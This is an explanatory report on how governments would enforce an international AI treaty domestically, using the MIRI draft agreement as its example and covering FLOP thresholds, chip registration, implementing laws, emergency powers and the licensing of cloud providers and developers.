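# Domestic enforcement of international AI treaties

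## What an AI treaty would require governments to do at home

An international AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit the development of the most powerful AI systems. It would bind only the states that sign it, called parties, but private companies train most of these systems, on chips they own or rent from other companies. A party would therefore have to keep its own agencies within the limits and also make everyone else under its jurisdiction obey them, which is called domestic enforcement. A government's capacity for domestic enforcement depends on its laws, its staff, the information it can get and the penalties it can impose.

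No treaty in force caps AI training, but researchers have drafted several that would. One of the fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published it in November 2025 with a commentary on most of its articles. Its duties are specific enough to check, which makes it a useful example.

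### The MIRI draft

The draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and they want a halt that could last decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the technical rules, though either country could veto a change. States that don't join would lose access to AI chips.

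The limits rest on a count of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP. Training a model consists of a vast number of these steps, and the total is a rough measure of how big the training run was. The draft has three bands:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, a party must ban the run.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the party must report the run before it starts and give the Technical Body all the training code and supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, must approve it in writing.
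- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without oversight.

A separate ban, with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. Many of those models are already public and no government can recall them, so the ban is meant only to prevent large modifications.

These thresholds are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the authors' count between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. The authors would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of operations instead. The thresholds would also change over time, since the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability keeps falling. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could change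 them immediately, but keeping the change beyond thirty days would require the Executive Council's agreement.

A cap on FLOP is hard to enforce unless someone knows where the chips are, and tracking them would be a large administrative task. The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. It defines a covered cluster as a group of connected chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Three standard eight-chip servers in the same building would qualify, and sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party must find every covered cluster in its territory, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register of locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and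 the Technical Body's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

The threshold of sixteen H100s would make an illegal training run on unregistered hardware very slow. At full speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Real training would take longer because it never uses the chips' full capacity. The threshold is much less effective for the other ban, because the same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days at full speed, or five months at half speed. Someone who downloaded an old open model and owned sixteen chips, with no duty to register them, could break that ban within half a year.

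Parties would also have to restrict research that would make AI more capable or undermine verification. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Parties would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

The wording of the domestic duties varies by article. Under Article I, a party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction. Under Article IV, it agrees not to conduct training runs above the thresholds, and not to "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. Under Article V, it "ensures" that covered clusters are in declared facilities, but it need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips. A government that passed a strict law and inspected diligently but still missed a hidden cluster would have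 made reasonable efforts, and arguably would have permitted nothing, but it would not have prevented the violation or ensured compliance. International lawyers call a duty of effort "due diligence", and whether a state is responsible for a private breach can depend on whether it accepted a duty of effort or a duty to achieve a result.

### Who has to obey

The draft does not nationalise anything. Large data centres stay where they are, under private ownership, with monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, which the authors consider tolerable because cloud customers already work that way. So the people and organisations a party must police are much the same ones that build and use AI today:

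- Frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. They would have to abandon any run above the ban and open their code and data for anything in the monitored band. They are easy to find and have the most to lose.
- Cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity. Their clusters go on the register, but the person training the model is a customer, and a government will struggle to see what the customer is doing if the provider cannot.
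- Chip sellers, including distributors and resellers. Their sales records are one of the main ways to find clusters that nobody has declared.
- Universities. A campus cluster above the limit counts exactly as a company's does, and some of the academics who use it would also come under the research restrictions.
- Start-ups, small groups and individuals. The authors set the limits so that hobbyists would not break them by accident, which leaves those who break them on purpose.

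Domestic enforcement was easier for nuclear arms control. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, and because the two governments owned the warheads, they could comply mostly by giving orders to their armed forces. The civil nuclear industry is a closer comparison because some of it is private, but it is small, with a little over 700 declared facilities worldwide monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The MIRI draft would cover any building with three servers of the relevant type. The chips also have lawful uses, and a machine that runs a permitted model can later be used to train a forbidden one.

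Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge this, and use the chemical weapons and ozone treaties as precedents for controlling private industry. For both, the US Congress passed implementing laws, which turn a treaty's duties into duties on people and companies. Their standard of success has no good precedent. They hold that a breakout to superintelligence must not happen even once, anywhere, so by that standard a party that controls 99% of its covered clusters has not done enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states low, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb.

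*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions rather than firms. Each government would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would judge whether that national system met the agreed standards, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. The plan centres on standards rather than a fixed ceiling on training, and it excludes military AI. The MIRI draft puts foreign inspectors inside the data centre and mostly assumes that the host government can do its part, whereas under certification the host government does the inspecting and the organisation assesses its competence before anything has gone wrong. Certification therefore depends heavily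 on national regulators, some of which barely exist.

### Cheating and losing control

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game at two tables. Governments bargain with each other at one table, and each bargains with its own legislature, parties and interest groups at the other. He distinguished two ways a deal can fail. In voluntary defection, a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so and nobody can hold it to the bargain. In involuntary defection, a government cannot deliver because ratification fails at home, as happened when the Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations after Woodrow Wilson had negotiated its Covenant in 1919.

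Putnam used "ratification" broadly, for any domestic process needed to endorse or implement an agreement. For an AI treaty, implementation would be the harder part. Involuntary defection here means that a state intends to keep its promise but cannot carry it out at home. This can happen even when the legislature has passed every law the treaty requires, because a company may ignore the law.

Discussions of AI treaties often merge the question of whether another government is cheating with the question of whether it can control its own people. If American intelligence found an undeclared data centre in China running a training job far above the treaty's limit, the Chinese government might have ordered it, ignored it or known nothing about it. The heat and power draw would be the same in each case, and so would the danger, if the draft treaty's premise about superintelligence is correct. Article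 II of the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, regardless of who is behind it or why.

Cheating and weak regulation call for different remedies. Sanctions may persuade a cheating government to comply, but they don't help a ministry that has too few inspectors, and could easily leave it with fewer. Help with training and equipment is the sensible response to a weak regulator, but a dishonest one would learn from it what inspectors look for.

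Most work on verification focuses on the first question. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods largely by how much access the suspected nation has to grant. Scher and colleagues give two examples of "threat actors" that could bring their agreement down: countries outside it and covert state-backed projects inside it. They don't list a company hiding from a government that is willing to comply, though their text does provide for whistleblowers and police investigations. Their remaining doubt about consolidating chips is also that a country could "purposefully undermine its own domestic centralization efforts".

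The focus on catching governments is partly habit, because the field borrowed its methods from arms control between two superpowers. It is also defensible, because a government can hide a project with the help of its army, secret services and power grid. A company has none of these, so a system that can catch a government should also catch a company.

That works only for large sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but covered clusters begin just above 16. For the range in between, which spans a factor of more than 600, the draft relies on "domestic authorities using various powers", working with the coalition's inspectors. The powers it mentions include compulsory reporting, access to sales and financial records, interviews with data-centre technicians and criminal investigation. These are reasonable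 tools, but each needs a statute behind it and people who know how to use it, and Scher and colleagues say little about how a party would get either. They seem to expect that a government frightened enough to sign would find the means. It might, but it would probably pass the laws sooner than it could find the inspectors.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have so far promised much less than this. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did agree to continue the dialogue, with another exchange in November, and to open a communication channel for AI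 incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) includes both official wordings, which match closely except that the White House uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", where Beijing uses "AI".

Before Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent said the main result was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Eight days later, Udinmwen reported that neither side had explained how this would work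 (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The Chinese account is vaguer. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no military commitment. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training or a duty to control companies. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

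The military understanding requires little domestic enforcement, since it concerns what the two governments do with their own forces. The incident channel requires more than it seems to, because a government can warn the other side only about incidents it knows of, and it depends on companies to report those that happen inside private laboratories.

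## From a signed treaty to a law that binds companies

Companies acquire no new duties when their government signs a treaty. Signing announces an intention to join, and ratification binds the state. Prosecutors can't charge a company until the legislature passes an implementing law that forbids the conduct and sets a penalty. An agency must then write regulations that specify details such as who must file which forms and when. Many treaties also require each party to name a national authority to collect companies' declarations and deal with the international body.

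In the United States, ratifying a treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, while passing an implementing law requires a majority in each house. A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by submitting the agreement to both houses as ordinary legislation, which is how Congress usually approves trade deals. A single bill can then approve the agreement and implement it, which could save a year or more for an AI treaty.

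### What a treaty does in national courts

Ratifying a treaty is often not enough to make it enforceable in American courts, even though the US Constitution calls treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". Police in Texas did not tell José Medellín, a Mexican citizen later sentenced to death, that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty on consular relations required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Texas could disregard both the ruling and the president, and Texas executed Medellín that August. The Court accepted that the United States had an international obligation, but found that the treaties behind it were not "self-executing",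 meaning that they did not operate as domestic law on their own. Only Congress could give them that effect.

The MIRI draft would almost certainly also need legislation from Congress before it bound companies, because its articles describe what "each Party" agrees to do. If the United States ratified it and Congress passed no such legislation, a company that trained a model above 10^24 FLOP would put the United States in breach of the treaty without breaking any American law.

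Courts can also narrow the implementing statute. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, giving her a minor burn on the thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose wording covers almost any harmful use of a toxic chemical. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six held that the law did not reach a local assault of this kind because Congress had not clearly said that it did. The other three thought the law did reach it and was to that extent unconstitutional.

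An AI statute would be easier to defend in court, because renting computing capacity and selling models are interstate business, which Congress can regulate even without a treaty. The statute would be most open to challenge when applied to a graduate student or hobbyist who owns slightly more than sixteen chips. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the chip threshold into the statute instead of relying on a broad phrase such as "dangerous AI activities", which the MIRI draft uses.

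The European Union can reach companies more directly. Treaties it concludes bind its institutions and all 27 member states, and an EU regulation applies to companies without national legislation. But member states remain responsible for national security and write most criminal law, so each would probably have to ratify an AI treaty too. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties. The constitution leaves open whether courts can apply them directly, and the government usually issues domestic rules to implement them. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its rules on chemical weapons in December 1995, sixteen months before the treaty entered into force.

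### The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good test because it regulates a large private industry and because its organisation, the OPCW, counts the laws that parties pass. Article VII requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. The ban must also apply to the party's citizens abroad. Parties must name a national authority, give one another legal assistance and inform the OPCW of the laws they have adopted.

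A further clause obliges each party to "not permit" forbidden activity in any place under its control, and the MIRI draft uses the same verb for training runs. Sims (2003) argued in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* that these words require a government to act, and that an unenforced prohibition does not satisfy them. On that reading, a party could not excuse a hidden cluster by showing that it had passed a law against it.

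The parties were slow to pass laws. Nearly six years after the treaty entered into force, only 42 of them, or 28%, had laws covering all the key areas, according to Sims. In 2013 the parties adopted new criteria, the "initial measures", which set the minimum for a country with no chemical plants to declare. They include definitions, controls on listed chemicals, penalties and a legal basis for regulations. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of 193 parties had reported an implementing law by July 31, 2025, and 130 had laws covering all the initial measures. Only 107 had such complete laws in 2013, so the number has risen by about two a year. At that pace, it would take more than thirty years for the remaining 63 parties to have them.

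Even these figures may overstate compliance, because the parties report on themselves. Of the 27 that had no law or had reported none, only nine answered the OPCW questionnaire in 2025. Twenty-five of the 27 had a draft law at some point, though some drafts have been stalled for years. Several governments admitted that they had no full overview of their own relevant laws. A complete set of laws shows only that a government could prosecute someone. Setting up an office is easier than passing a law, and 192 parties, all but Somalia, have a national authority.

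Fewer parties have put amendments into national law than the original text. In 2019 the parties agreed to add substances to the treaty's list of the most dangerous chemicals, and the change became binding on all of them on June 7, 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that only 82 parties had brought it into their national law. An update can apply automatically where national law refers to the treaty's list, but countries that copied the list into a statute or regulation must amend their own text. This problem matters more for AI than for chemicals because the FLOP thresholds in the MIRI draft could change overnight, and a national law that copied the old number could soon be out of date.

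US courts may not enforce automatic updates to a treaty. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group tried to enforce a decision that the parties to the ozone treaty had made after ratification. A federal appeals court held that such decisions were not domestic law, and doubted that Congress could delegate lawmaking to an international body. An American AI statute would therefore probably need to let a federal agency adopt each new threshold, under a short deadline.

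### Three years against 120 days

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it on April 25, 1997, four days before it entered into force. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, set out most of the later steps. The bureau, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the dates of the first declarations and inspection.

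| Step in the United States | Date | Days after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing act becomes law | October 21, 1998 | 540 |
| Commerce publishes export rules | May 18, 1999 | 749 |
| President Clinton divides the work among agencies | June 25, 1999 | 787 |
| Commerce proposes rules for industry | July 21, 1999 | 813 |
| Commerce issues the rules for industry | December 30, 1999 | 975 |
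| First industry declarations go to the OPCW | March 2000 | about 1,050 |
| Inspectors complete the first industry inspection | May 2000 | about 1,100 |

The treaty allowed thirty days for initial declarations. The United States declared its weapons on time because the government owned them, but its industry declarations were almost three years late. Before the act passed, the Commerce Department had no authority to require private plants to file them.

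The MIRI draft allows 120 days to consolidate and register covered clusters. The American chemical weapons statute alone took more than four times as long. Even the last stage of rule-writing, from proposal to published rule, took 162 days, though only 18 respondents commented on the proposal.

The comparison is somewhat harsh, because few members of Congress in 1997 thought that a delay in chemical declarations would endanger the country, and the act eventually passed as part of a huge spending bill. Legislators who feared superintelligence would presumably act faster. American agencies can also skip the public comment period for good cause or when a rule concerns foreign affairs.

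A better way to deal with the delay is to pass the laws before the treaty enters into force. Australia passed its chemical weapons law in 1994, Canada in 1995 and the United Kingdom in 1996, all before the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. An AI treaty could require this order by entering into force only once the United States and China had both passed their laws. The 120 days would then be a deadline for inspectors and chip owners, since the legislators would already have finished. The drawback is that training would continue without limits while the legislatures debated, and either one could block the treaty by not acting. Scher and colleagues cite the American act as a precedent but don't discuss how long it took.

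### The AI laws a treaty could build on

No major jurisdiction caps the size of training runs or makes every owner of a covered cluster register it. Some have agencies and reporting duties that an implementing law could extend.

The EU AI Act is the strongest base for such a law. Developers of the largest general-purpose models, which the act identifies partly by the amount of computation used to train them, must notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, including by ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But the act regulates models placed on the European market, so a company that trained a very large model without releasing it could fall largely outside the act.

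California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a shorter deadline for incident reports. California added a law on audit standards in September, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). These laws would give a federal regulator useful information about the biggest companies, but they don't restrict which models those companies can train.

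Chinese rules also concentrate on services. Since 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. China therefore has a working registration system for chatbots but would need new rules for training runs and chips.

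Much of American federal policy on AI has no basis in statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation that would override (pre-empt) them. He cannot pre-empt them by executive order alone. A statute implementing a treaty would override any state law that conflicted with it, which would suit a treaty that needs one national rule. Pre-empting state laws without putting federal duties in their place would be a step backwards, because it would remove the main American statutes written for frontier developers.

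An executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would deal with the government before releasing their strongest models. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) noted that it could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review, with submitted models held in high-security environments.

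The framework may be less voluntary in practice than its name suggests. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created licensing anyway. Its best example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released only to selected partners in June, at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center is a think tank hostile to Trump, but OpenAI itself announced the request. The episode suggests that a few large companies will obey the White House even when it cites no law. Such compliance would be of some help to a treaty, although courts cannot enforce these requests and foreign governments have no published rule to check.

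The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is public but even weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a single page calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it refers only vaguely to future laws, and The News International found that it contains no consequences for a company that ignores it. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wanted the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders, which would at least have given the government findings to act on.

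Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord "a start". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A treaty would most need the power to block training, because no American agency clearly has it now. However, Amodei opposes a general pause, and his plan is for frontier laboratories, so it would leave out most of the smaller clusters on the MIRI register.

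### How far emergency powers could go

A president who had ratified a treaty but was still waiting for Congress would look for older statutes to use. The chemical weapons case provides a precedent. The 1998 act did not authorize import restrictions, so the Bureau of Export Administration relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), under an emergency Clinton had declared in 1994.

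IEEPA lets a president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. A president could probably use it to stop chip imports and cut off foreign customers of American cloud providers. It is poorly suited to regulating an American company that trains a model on chips it already owns in Texas.

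The government tried a different shortcut on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters in private, often to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. This one covered access to two models, Mythos and Fable, by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

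No statute or regulation could have worked as quickly. The head of the export control bureau later told a House committee that the order had not needed review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026). But the legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised in three published opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

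Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The episode shows that the government can stop a cooperative company from offering a model, but not whether it could have stopped one that fought the controls. It also provides little evidence about whether the government could stop training. A similar letter could keep foreign engineers off a project, which would hurt most American laboratories, but a team of US citizens could continue the work.

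A president who directly orders companies to stop training or move chips without authority from Congress risks the same outcome as in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later because Congress had given him no such power. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could consolidate chips through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation, but a president needs authority from Congress for that too. A ratified treaty would strengthen the case for an emergency order only slightly, since President Bush made much the same argument in *Medellín* and lost.

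In the United States, courts and new presidents often end emergency measures sooner than the time limits written into law would. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed some for decades. President Biden's order under the Defense Production Act made developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. Trump's own tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lasted just over a year before the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the act did not authorise them. European time limits are more explicit. British emergency regulations lapse after thirty days unless ministers make them again, and the EU's 2022 emergency rules on gas use initially ran for one year.

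Emergency orders might therefore bind large American developers for several months, perhaps a year, especially if the companies did not want to fight them. But the chemical weapons act took eighteen months to pass. The orders would be weakest against an owner of a few dozen chips who has no foreign customers or staff. The MIRI draft would require the government to register that owner's cluster by day 120.

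## Licensing chip owners, cloud providers and AI developers

After passing its implementing law, a government still has to find out who owns AI chips and what the owners are doing with them. Licensing is the usual way to do this. The law forbids an activity without permission, so anyone who wants to continue it lawfully has to apply. To implement the MIRI draft, a party would need to require owners of covered clusters to register their chips, cloud providers to check their customers and report large computing jobs, and developers to get approval before a training run. The draft's obligations fall on governments, so each party would have to design the forms and decide which office reviews them.

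### Chip owners

An owner first has to work out whether the rules apply. The draft uses a measure from American export controls, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A cluster is covered if the combined TPP of its chips is more than 253,440. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so two servers with eight H100s each total exactly 253,440 and are not covered. Chips are counted together if they are in the same place, are connected by links that carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same job.

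The owner would then tell the national regulator the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. The regulator would check this against sellers' invoices, inspect the site, and pass the entry on to the Technical Body, whose inspectors can join the visit. To move chips, the owner would have to file again more than 14 days ahead, because the treaty requires 14 days' notice from the government. Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty could start with the biggest sites, covering those above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. That would suit a regulator with few staff, though they warn that it also gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

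The simplest way to evade registration is to file nothing, as when an owner of three servers claims that the third belongs to a sister company to stay under the limit. The draft forbids splitting clusters or rotating chips between sites to avoid the limit, and invoices should expose the clumsier attempts. It is harder to catch an owner who registers every chip correctly, sells some of them and keeps submitting the same list every 90 days. Because the filings remain consistent, detecting the sale requires a physical inspection or chips that report their location.

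Congress is close to requiring location checks, but only for chips abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Commerce could choose on-site audits or a system in which the chip sends a signal that reveals its location. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which could give an owner time to move things before the auditors arrive.

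On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed for the three bills, which include the Chip Security Act. None of them was law as of December 4.

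The chip industry has given conflicting answers about whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives did not put this in writing. Faisal also reported Nvidia's November 30 announcement that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. That makes the technical objection hard to sustain. The bill would still leave a large gap in a treaty register, because it does not cover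 chips inside the United States, where a great many of them are.

### Cloud providers

A cloud provider would register its chips like any other owner. Its licence would also require it to run a know-your-customer check and report any customer whose jobs approach the treaty's limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a check that covers the customer's identity, ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. Providers could base the reports on billing records, since they already log which chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network connections. Ansari also discusses Egan and Heim's proposal that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal limit, without looking at anyone's data or code.

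Chip-hours are simple to convert to FLOP. Many developers train in FP8, a low-precision number format that doubles an H100's speed. At half utilisation, a realistic but optimistic rate, one H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. A customer would reach 10^22 FLOP after about 2,800 chip-hours and 10^24 after about 280,000. At 2025 rental prices of roughly $2 to $3 an hour, the smaller job would cost between $6,000 and $8,000. A reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP would therefore cover many customers, most of them of no interest to a treaty regulator. Providers would have to automate the reports, and the regulator could check only a sample.

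A dishonest customer might use a front company with a real address and a hidden owner, or claim to be running an existing model while training a new one. It might also divide the work among several providers so that no single provider's records would reveal a large job. Software can help detect undeclared training. In one test that Ansari cites, a classifier used signs such as power draw and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their jobs. Even with honest customers, if the classifier were wrong equally often about training and other work, a provider with 10,000 non-training jobs a day would wrongly flag about 500 of them.

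The cloud provider may also be hiding violations of its own. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. A regulator would learn very little by relying on such a company to screen its customers, so it would need to interview some of them itself.

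The United States has no general requirement that cloud providers check who trains models on their chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers, and the Commerce Department proposed rules for these checks in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the rules were final. The Cloud Security Act, which two congressmen introduced in June 2026, would allow but not require providers to report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). One of the stricter American requirements applies to companies in China that buy certain licensed chips. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, they must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely.

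A rule on remote access has been in force since November 19, 2026. Commerce had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The new rule mostly avoids that problem by licensing the chips instead. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is based there. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive, and that linked data centres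 count as one. Commerce is taking comments until January 19, and the defence bill may put limits on remote access into statute.

The rule gives operators abroad a reason to find out who owns their customers, which a treaty regulator could build on. But the rule's limit of 12 million TPP is about 758 H100s, or 47 times the MIRI limit. At the same speed as before, that many chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. A Chinese company could rent slightly fewer chips and finish a run that the treaty bans in about the same time, without anyone needing a licence under this rule. An American customer could do so on any number of chips, because the rule applies based only on where a company has its headquarters.

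### Developers

A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit its training code, data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The national regulator would check the application and forward it to the Technical Body, whose staff could read sensitive material at the training site. The code could use only methods on the Technical Body's whitelist. During the run, the developer could make small changes that the Technical Body had approved in advance, but would have to hand over copies of the partly trained model on request and stop if monitoring showed that the model had worrying abilities. The Technical Body could exempt projects such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP.

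The American and Chinese inspectors make the final decision. A French regulator could therefore refuse a French company's application but could not approve it, which may make some governments less keen to staff the office properly.

Officials can test the FLOP estimate with a rule of thumb that multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and by the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the published figure. A developer could defeat this test by declaring only half of its data, so the regulator should also compare the estimate with the data centre's logs. If a developer declared 5 × 10^23 FLOP but its chips ran for 280,000 hours, it would have to explain the figures.

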